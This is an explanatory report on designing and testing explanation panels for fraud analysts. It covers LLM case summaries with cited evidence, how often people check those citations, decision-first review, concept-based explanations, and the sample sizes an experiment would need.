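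The two positions are compatible, since a narrative can help an analyst understand why the model gave a score and still make them less likely to question it. The evidence that narratives discourage questioning is stronger because researchers measured what people did, but those people had little expertise or stake in the outcome, so OCBC's analysts may be harder to persuade. Until someone times their reviews and counts their errors, a bank has more reason to use narratives to reduce writing work than to expect better decisions from them.

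### Making the model cite evidence and list objections

A bank can specify what a language model's explanation must contain. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) proposes a design for handling money-laundering alerts. The software first collects relevant transactions, customer details, bank policies and similar past cases, and gives each item an identifier. The language model then recommends whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate the alert, and must cite these identifiers in every paragraph. It lists supporting evidence separately from contradictory or missing evidence.

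For the customer with the $9,000 inflow, the supporting evidence would include the sudden increase, the contradicting evidence would include the employer's name on the payment, and the missing evidence might be a payslip. An analyst can then see what would settle the case, whereas OCBC's format would show only the increase.

A separate program checks that each cited item exists and that amounts and dates match. If either check fails, it sends the text back for correction. The software also removes an important piece of cited evidence and runs the case again. If the language model still reaches the same conclusion for the same stated reason, the recommendation did not depend on that evidence.

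Torres and colleagues tested the design by computation on synthetic data.

| Measure | Language model alone | With retrieved evidence | With evidence and removal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that exist | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences that the cited evidence supports | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Rate of inconsistent numbers | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Rate of invented policies | 14% | 5% | 2% |
| Appropriate response when key evidence is removed | 39% | 57% | 76% |

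Giving the model evidence to cite produced most of the improvement in citations, but the full design still leaves errors for the analyst to find. If 88% of sentences have support and errors occur independently, 47% of five-sentence summaries contain at least one unsupported sentence. An unsupported sentence will usually still have a citation beside it, so an analyst who only checks that a citation is there will miss the problem.

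Listing objections is sensible, but the researchers did not test the design with analysts, so its effect on fraud decisions is unknown. They leave expert review to future work. They also did not measure whether the list of contradicting evidence is complete. An incomplete list could be worse than none if analysts take a short list of objections to mean that few exist.

### Whether people follow citations

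Citations helped in a task that resembles document-heavy fraud work. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied 66 law students who reviewed debt cases in which the court had ruled against an absent defendant. The students judged whether each case met seven legal requirements, such as proof of the last payment date. In half of the reviews, students had an AI assistant that gave a recommendation, a short explanation, and quotes or tables linked to the original page. The software kept only quotes it could find in the case files.

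Students with the assistant were correct about 94% of the time, compared with 88% without it, and took about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. They caught most of the assistant's errors but accepted some that unaided students avoided. Time savings were clearest when students had to search several pages for a fact. They were smaller, and not statistically significant, when the evidence was easy to find or students had to reason about a chain of documents.

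This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification. In fraud review, a link to the records would save the analyst a similar search, but the analyst would still have to decide whether the customer is a thief.

The experiment can't show how much the citations contributed, because no group saw the recommendations without them. The assistant alone was correct about 93% of the time, so students could have gained most of the improvement by accepting every recommendation. Worledge and colleagues don't report how often students opened the cited pages.

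Studies of chatbots suggest that many people don't check the sources cited in answers. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that users hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every system it tested. On ChatGPT, they hovered about 22% of the time and clicked about 12%. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), 83 of the 197 participants who saw citations (42%) checked at least one. Professional analysts may check more often, because they have a duty to verify and because some security analysts adopted an AI companion only after it attached screenshots of its sources. However, time pressure may make them check less often.

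People tend to open citations when they already have doubts. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, people who checked more citations gave the answers lower trust ratings. When they checked citations that the researchers had chosen at random, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. Citations can therefore help a sceptical analyst catch a bad summary, but an analyst who already finds the summary convincing is less likely to check them.

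People can open another source without properly checking a language model's answer. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, yet many still relied too much on a chatbot. Some of those who trusted the chatbot most used it to check its own answer. A fraud analyst would make the same mistake by asking the language model that wrote a case summary whether the summary is correct.

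## Designing and testing an explanation panel

When Amarasinghe and colleagues asked the merchant's three analysts how to improve the explanations, the analysts asked for reasons they could easily check against the rest of the order or their team's usual practice, and a record of how accurate similar explanations had been. One also wanted all the important data in a single window, and none asked for a better attribution method. No published experiment seems to have tested how the requested changes affect fraud analysts' decisions, so they are still promising guesses.

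### Reasons that link to the record

In a panel with links, each reason stores a reference to the record behind it, so an analyst can open the order, address or device with one click. Each reason should also give the comparison in full, because "$640, against an average of $160 over eight orders" is easier to check than "4 times higher".

Links mainly save time for analysts who already confirm the panel's values by hand. This saving seems to matter, since the security analysts quickly adopted an AI companion once it attached screenshots. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* similarly recommends building police analysts' traditional table of offenders' behaviour into the AI tool.

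The danger is that analysts check only what is easy to check, and six confirmed facts can feel like six pieces of evidence.

An explanation can also help without making the AI's answer easier to verify. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) disputes Fok and Weld's claim that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the AI's answer. For example, a note that the model often misjudges gift-card orders doesn't help an analyst check its answer on the current order, but it gives the analyst a good reason to rely on other evidence.

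### The team's past decisions

The software can look up recent orders flagged for the same main reasons and tally the analysts' decisions. The panel might then display "Your team declined 31 of the last 40 orders like this." This would help new analysts most, and it might show experienced ones that their habits differ from their colleagues'.

A panel that shows a count of analysts' past decisions can perpetuate their shared mistakes. If the team has been declining honest customers because of an unusual browser version, the panel will recommend that the next analyst do the same.

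Individual analysts are also an imperfect standard. Before Feedzai used three in-house fraud experts to train a model, it tested them on a small set of transactions and found they were 64%, 61% and 60% accurate. The panel should therefore show outcomes next to decisions: "Declined 31 of 40. Of the 40, 12 were fraudulent." If the team doesn't know the outcomes, it is safer to leave the decisions out.

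### A track record for each reason

To answer "How accurate was this explanation before?", the panel should show the fraud rate for orders with that reason beside the rate for the whole review band, such as "26% fraudulent, compared with 15% of all reviewed orders." A reason can be useful even if it is wrong most of the time. If 26% of orders with a certain red line are fraudulent, the line wrongly suggests fraud in 74% of cases, but at this merchant declining is cheaper once the chance of fraud exceeds 21%. Describing the reason as "26% accurate" would lead analysts to ignore it.

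Calculating that rate from disputes alone can make it far too low. Suppose 200 past orders had a red line for a new shipping address, and 60 of them were fraudulent. Analysts declined 100 orders, including 45 of the frauds, and approved the other 100, including 15 frauds. Only approved orders lead to disputes, so the panel would show a fraud rate of 15% instead of 30%. If analysts had declined more of the frauds, the panel would show an even lower rate, and a new shipping address would look even less suspicious.

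The merchant can correct this by investigating a random sample of declined orders. If it investigates 20 of the 100 and finds nine frauds, it can infer that roughly 45 of the 100 were fraudulent and use that to estimate the true rate. The panel should also show how many cases the rate is based on and start a new count when retraining the model changes what the reason means.

Some indirect evidence supports telling people about errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which participants classified fictitious tissue samples with help from a biased AI, and warnings made them less likely to adopt its bias. But a general warning is much less specific than a fraud rate for each reason, and the participants were not doing their own jobs.

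### One window

The merchant's analysts had to scroll through a long page of transaction details. A fixed pane could show the score, the main reasons and the records those reasons refer to, which would save analysts time searching.

This is probably the riskiest of the four suggestions, because the explanation would determine what analysts see first. If the model has missed a new kind of fraud, the evidence for it will be further down the page, and an analyst in a hurry may never reach it. A safer pane always shows certain fields, such as recent password changes and whether the device is new, however little they affected the score. During a trial, the team should also count how often the decisive evidence was outside the pane.

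### Principles from banking-fraud experts

In *Towards Design Principles for User-Centric Explainable AI in Fraud Detection*, Cirqueira, Helfert and Bezbradica (2021) started from 13 tasks that fraud experts perform when they review a case. They matched these tasks with existing explanation methods and arrived at five design principles.

| Principle | What the screen could show |
|---|---|
| Show the model's abilities and limits | Its confidence, and examples of cases that fool it |
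| Let experts compare cases | Similar and dissimilar past transactions |
| Show what matters to the model in general | A ranking of inputs over all transactions |
| Use readable rules | "New device and unknown recipient: usually classed as suspicious" |
| Show what affected this case | The effect of each input, and links to other inputs and past transactions |

The list helps designers spot what a panel lacks. For instance, a standard attribution panel covers only part of the last row. But a screen with all five would be crowded, and the merchant's analysts spent about 38 seconds of their own time on an average order with the score alone. The general ranking of inputs hardly changes from one order to the next, so it belongs in training. One of the experts suggested using the attributions to filter cases and the other methods only for critical ones, which would fit a system where analysts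 can escalate.

The evidence for the principles is weak. Three experts at one bank, interviewed for an hour each, found the principles clear and likely to be useful, but didn't see a working interface. Cirqueira and colleagues also ran a simulation without people, using a model trained on transactions from ten customers. In six of eight cases, changing the inputs that two of the explanation methods ranked highest flipped the model's prediction sooner than changing random inputs did. This suggests the attributions were usually better than chance at describing the model, but the simulation didn't test whether they help an analyst.

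### Explanations in analysts' own concepts

A panel that showed concepts instead of model inputs would explain a score in terms that analysts already use. *Weakly Supervised Multi-task Learning for Concept-based Explainability* (2021), from Feedzai's research on fraud detection, contrasts the concept "Suspicious payment" with the input "MCC=7801", a code for a type of merchant.

*Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) describes JOEL, a Feedzai neural network that predicts which concepts apply to a transaction and then uses those predictions to estimate the risk of fraud. Labelling millions of transactions by hand would take too long, so the researchers labelled them using a merchant's old fraud rules. For example, they linked the rule "User tried *n* different cards last week" to the concepts "Suspicious customer" and "Suspicious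 payment". About 300 such links produced labels for 9.3 million transactions. Three fraud experts then labelled 1,561 transactions by hand, and the researchers used 1,000 to retrain the model and 561 to test it.

The table shows how well the model agreed with the experts, measured as the chance that it ranks a transaction with the concept above one without it. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Concept | Trained on rules only | After the experts' labels |
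|---|---|---|
| Suspicious items | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Suspicious IP address | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Suspicious device | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Suspicious customer | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| All details match | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Nothing suspicious | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Good customer history | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Average of all 12 concepts | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The average improved, but the model still tended to score each of the three reassuring concepts higher on orders where the experts did not think it applied. A panel built on this model would tend to show "Good customer history" for customers whose history the experts did not consider good. In a queue where 85% of orders are honest, analysts need reliable reasons to approve as much as to decline. Balayan and colleagues suggest that the experts may have understood some concepts differently, so a team should first check whether its analysts agree on what each concept means.

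A merchant may not want to replace its fraud model to get concepts. *ConceptDistil* (Bento, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) keeps the existing model and trains a second one to predict the concepts and imitate the score. When the second model imitated a tree-based model, its agreement with human concept labels was 0.76 on the same scale, and its scores differed from the original by 8.6 percentage points on average. On the merchant's scale of 0 to 1000, that would be 86 points, and the review band is only 117 points wide. The second model could therefore explain a score noticeably different from the one on the screen. Its formula also gives every concept a contribution of zero or more, so it cannot show "Good customer history" as lowering the score.

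Concepts also need ongoing work. Fraud analysts labelled 2,643 transactions for *DiConStruct* (2024), a later system that arranges concepts in a causal structure. It takes less work to add up ordinary Shapley values under headings that analysts choose. In the camera panel, the new address and the distance would combine into "Location, +175", and the two green lines into "Customer history, −90". This method needs no new labels and keeps the link to the original model. No study cited here tested whether either kind of concept improves analysts' decisions.

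### Asking for a decision before showing the score

Cognitive forcing functions are measures that make people stop and think before accepting advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to safety checks in medicine and aviation, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. In the simplest version for fraud review, the analyst chooses approve, decline or escalate before the score and panel appear.

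In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestions and explanations on 199 online participants. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a photographed meal and replace it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

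| | Right ingredient, all cases | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs, combined | 57% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled correct answers when the AI was wrong, but barely changed overall accuracy. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, offsetting most of the gain. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a delay.

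This tradeoff is worthwhile in fraud review if analysts resist more of the scores that wrongly lean towards approval, because those scores lead to the merchant's most expensive mistakes. The merchant loses money and time if analysts mostly resist correct scores.

Forcing doesn't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three such measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) compared the two sequences with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional decision before seeing the AI's findings considered its advice less useful.

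Asking analysts for a decision before they see the score on every order would lose some of the time the score saves. A team could instead ask for one on expensive orders and on a random 5% of the rest. The random sample would also show how often the score changes analysts' minds, and whether it changes them for the better.

### The camera order with two panels

The $640 camera order shows how some of these changes could work. The plain panel has six attributions, and the revised panel keeps them and adds the records behind the four red lines.

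| Plain panel | Added in the revised panel |
|---|---|
| Shipping address first used today, +120 | The recipient has the customer's surname |
| Amount 4 times the card's usual order, +95 | The account has an undisputed order for a $590 lens, paid with an older card |
| Internet connection 900 km from billing address, +55 | The customer used the same phone for nine of 11 earlier orders |
| Four orders with this card in 24 hours, +40 | The other three were a camera bag, a memory card and a tripod, ordered from the same phone |

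The revised panel also shows the fraud rates from the earlier example. When the amount was listed as a reason, 26% of orders were fraudulent, but the rate was only 10% for orders from accounts with an earlier undisputed order of similar size.

An analyst who sees the plain panel and uses the 26% rate should decline, because the expected loss is 0.26 × 3 × $640, or about $500, for approving and 0.74 × 0.8 × $640, or about $380, for declining. With the revised panel and the 10% rate, the expected loss is about $190 for approving and $460 for declining, so the analyst should approve. Without the revised panel, the analyst could have found the lens only by searching the order history.

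The 10% figure comes from five frauds in 50 orders, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%. The top of that range is at the merchant's threshold. The phone and the other purchases also support approval, but the panel should show that the 10% is based on 50 orders so that analysts don't treat it as exact.

Now suppose the phone is new and someone changed the account's password an hour ago. The analyst should escalate the order, because the lens and the 11 undisputed orders then show only that the account's owner is honest, not that the owner placed it. The revised panel, which puts the lens at the top of the screen, could make this fraud easier to miss than the plain panel would, unless the password change is always visible.

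### Estimating the most a panel could add

Before building anything, a team can estimate how much better its analysts could do with the information they already have. Guo and colleagues do this by imagining an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each combination of facts goes with fraud and always picks the action with the best expected result. The average result is

$$R_X = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_a \, \mathbb{E}[u(a,s) \mid x]\right]$$

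where *x* is the information about an order, *a* is the action, *s* is the truth about the order, and *u* is the value of taking that action given the truth. No one with the same information can do better on average.

Suppose the information on the merchant's screen divides orders of $100 into three groups.

| Group | Share of orders | Fraud rate | Loss if approved | Loss if declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
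| Low risk | 60% | 4% | $12.00 | $76.80 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 20% | $60.00 | $64.00 |
| High risk | 10% | 66% | $198.00 | $27.20 |

The ideal decision-maker approves the low and medium groups and declines the high one, for an average loss of about $28 per order. Approving every order would lose $45, so the information is worth $17 per order. The merchant's analysts lost about $31 per order with the score alone, so they already saved $14 of that $17. A panel that helped them use the same information perfectly would save another $3.

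Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation calculated from the order's data and the score cannot improve an ideal decision-maker's performance, because the ideal decision-maker could already work out everything in it. It can only help real people get closer to that performance. New information, such as records from another merchant, can improve even the ideal decision-maker's performance.

A panel that made analysts perfect would be worth about $3 per transaction. When the queue is full, review time is worth 27 cents a second, so even that panel would lose money if it took more than 11 seconds to read, and TreeSHAP added 16 seconds. On a quiet day, reading time costs only a few cents, so the panel may be worth testing.

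With real data, each group of orders must be large enough to give a reliable fraud rate. If every order were its own group, the ideal decision-maker would seem to know every outcome. Guo and colleagues therefore combine similar cases and check the result on data they held back. Analysts may also know things that are not in the data. To test for this, the team can add the analysts' decisions to the information the ideal decision-maker uses and see whether its performance improves.

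Guo and colleagues used the method to help explain the results of two earlier studies. In one, explanations of product-review ratings offered almost no information that people had not already used, and none clearly improved accuracy. In the other, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and did poorly without help. Highlighting the words that influenced the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by seven. Without the random highlighting for comparison, most of the 10-point gain would have been wrongly credited to the explanation.

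A simulation can also screen out weak designs. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes how to train an algorithm on the same information a person would see and measure how well it makes the decision. Martin and Chen (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, applied this to e-commerce fraud and found that no explanation method beat the version without explanations, the same result as with real analysts. This match is limited evidence for the method, because an algorithm that already has the order's data has little to learn from an explanation calculated from it. A simulation can show that a panel contains useful information, but not that a busy analyst will use it.

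### Setting up the test

The test needs five arms: data only, data with the score, the plain panel, the revised panel and a placebo. The most important comparison is between the revised panel and data with the score. The placebo should look exactly like the revised panel, with working links and true records, but the inputs it shows should be chosen at random. If analysts do as well with the placebo as with the revised panel, the choice of reasons isn't helping them, though the layout or the convenient links may be.

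The orders should be real ones from the review band, old enough for disputes to have arrived, with fraud at its actual rate of 15%. Analysts should be able to escalate. Amarasinghe and colleagues also recommend reminding them to work towards their normal targets.

Each analyst should work through all five arms in a random sequence, in blocks of 200 orders, then repeat this three times with a new sequence each time. This avoids the fixed sequence used in the merchant's experiments. Habits from the previous panel may carry over, so each block should start with some practice orders that don't count.

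Different analysts should review the same orders in different arms. Otherwise, one arm may look better just because its frauds involved less money. If three analysts review each order, 12,000 reviews would need only 4,000 orders.

After each block, analysts should learn which orders they got wrong. This feedback is faster and more complete than they get at work, so the test may show more learning than the panel would produce in practice. The team could hide some results to make the feedback more realistic.

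### What to measure

The main measure is the value lost through wrong decisions, expressed as PDR or dollars per order. The second is time, with the analyst's own review time measured separately from the time for escalations.

The team also needs to know how often analysts follow the score when it is wrong. If it chooses a cut-off inside the review band before the test, it can calculate how often analysts in each arm follow wrong scores and how often they follow correct ones. A good panel lowers the rate for wrong scores without lowering the rate for correct scores much. If both rates rise, the panel is only making analysts agree with the score more often.

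*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* offers a useful template for the log, with fields for the analyst, their decision and confidence, the times, the case data, the model's prediction and the explanation shown. For a revised panel, the team should also record which links the analyst opened and whether they escalated the case.

Interviews help explain the numbers. Interviewers should ask about each panel soon after its block, so that it is clear which panel the analyst means. They should also have a few of the analyst's own decisions on the screen, and can then compare the analyst's recollections with the log.

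### How many orders

With the score alone, the merchant's analysts made errors on about 18% of orders. Suppose the team wants to detect a fall to 15%. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, each arm needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.18 \times 0.82 + 0.15 \times 0.85)}{(0.18 - 0.15)^2} \approx 2{,}400$$

orders. Five arms need 12,000 reviews. At a minute each, that is 200 hours of work, or about 67 hours for each of three analysts.

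The merchant experiment had 500 orders per arm. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimate that this gave them almost a 70% chance of detecting the slowdown from explanations. The same sample size would have given them only about a 25% chance of detecting this fall in errors.

An arm of 2,400 orders contains about 360 frauds, nearly enough to detect a 10-point rise in the share that analysts catch. A financial effect is harder to detect because the margin of error for a difference in PDR would still be about 0.9 points either way, or $3.10 per order. That is roughly all that a perfect panel could save in the example above. Using the same orders in several arms should narrow this margin.

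These numbers apply only if every analyst uses every panel. If the team gives different panels to different analysts, differences between the analysts add to the uncertainty, and the team may need several times as many reviews.

### When to drop the explanation

Before seeing any results, the team should write down its rules for dropping the panel. Otherwise, it will probably find some measure on which the panel looks good, most likely an increase in analysts' confidence.

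Suppose the revised panel saves $1.20 per order compared with the score alone, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of $0.40 to a gain of $2.80, and adds 12 seconds of review time. When the queue is full, that extra time costs about $3.28, which is more than the top of the interval, so the merchant should remove the panel at busy times. On a quiet day, the extra time costs only $0.10. The interval includes values above and below that, so the result is undecided, and the merchant could keep the panel for a random half of orders to collect more data.

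Other results would also justify dropping it:

- **Analysts follow wrong scores more often, and losses don't fall.** The panel is encouraging over-reliance, even if analysts like it.
- **The placebo does as well as the real panel, within a margin the team chose in advance.** The team should drop the attributions and keep any part of the layout that saved time.
- **Analysts catch fewer frauds, and the extra losses exceed the savings from honest orders.** A gain in plain accuracy doesn't make up for this.

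If the panel helps only with certain orders, such as expensive ones, the team should repeat the test on those orders before limiting the panel to them, because when a test compares many groups, one will often seem to benefit by chance. If auditors need a reason for every score, the software can store the explanation with the case without showing it to the analyst.
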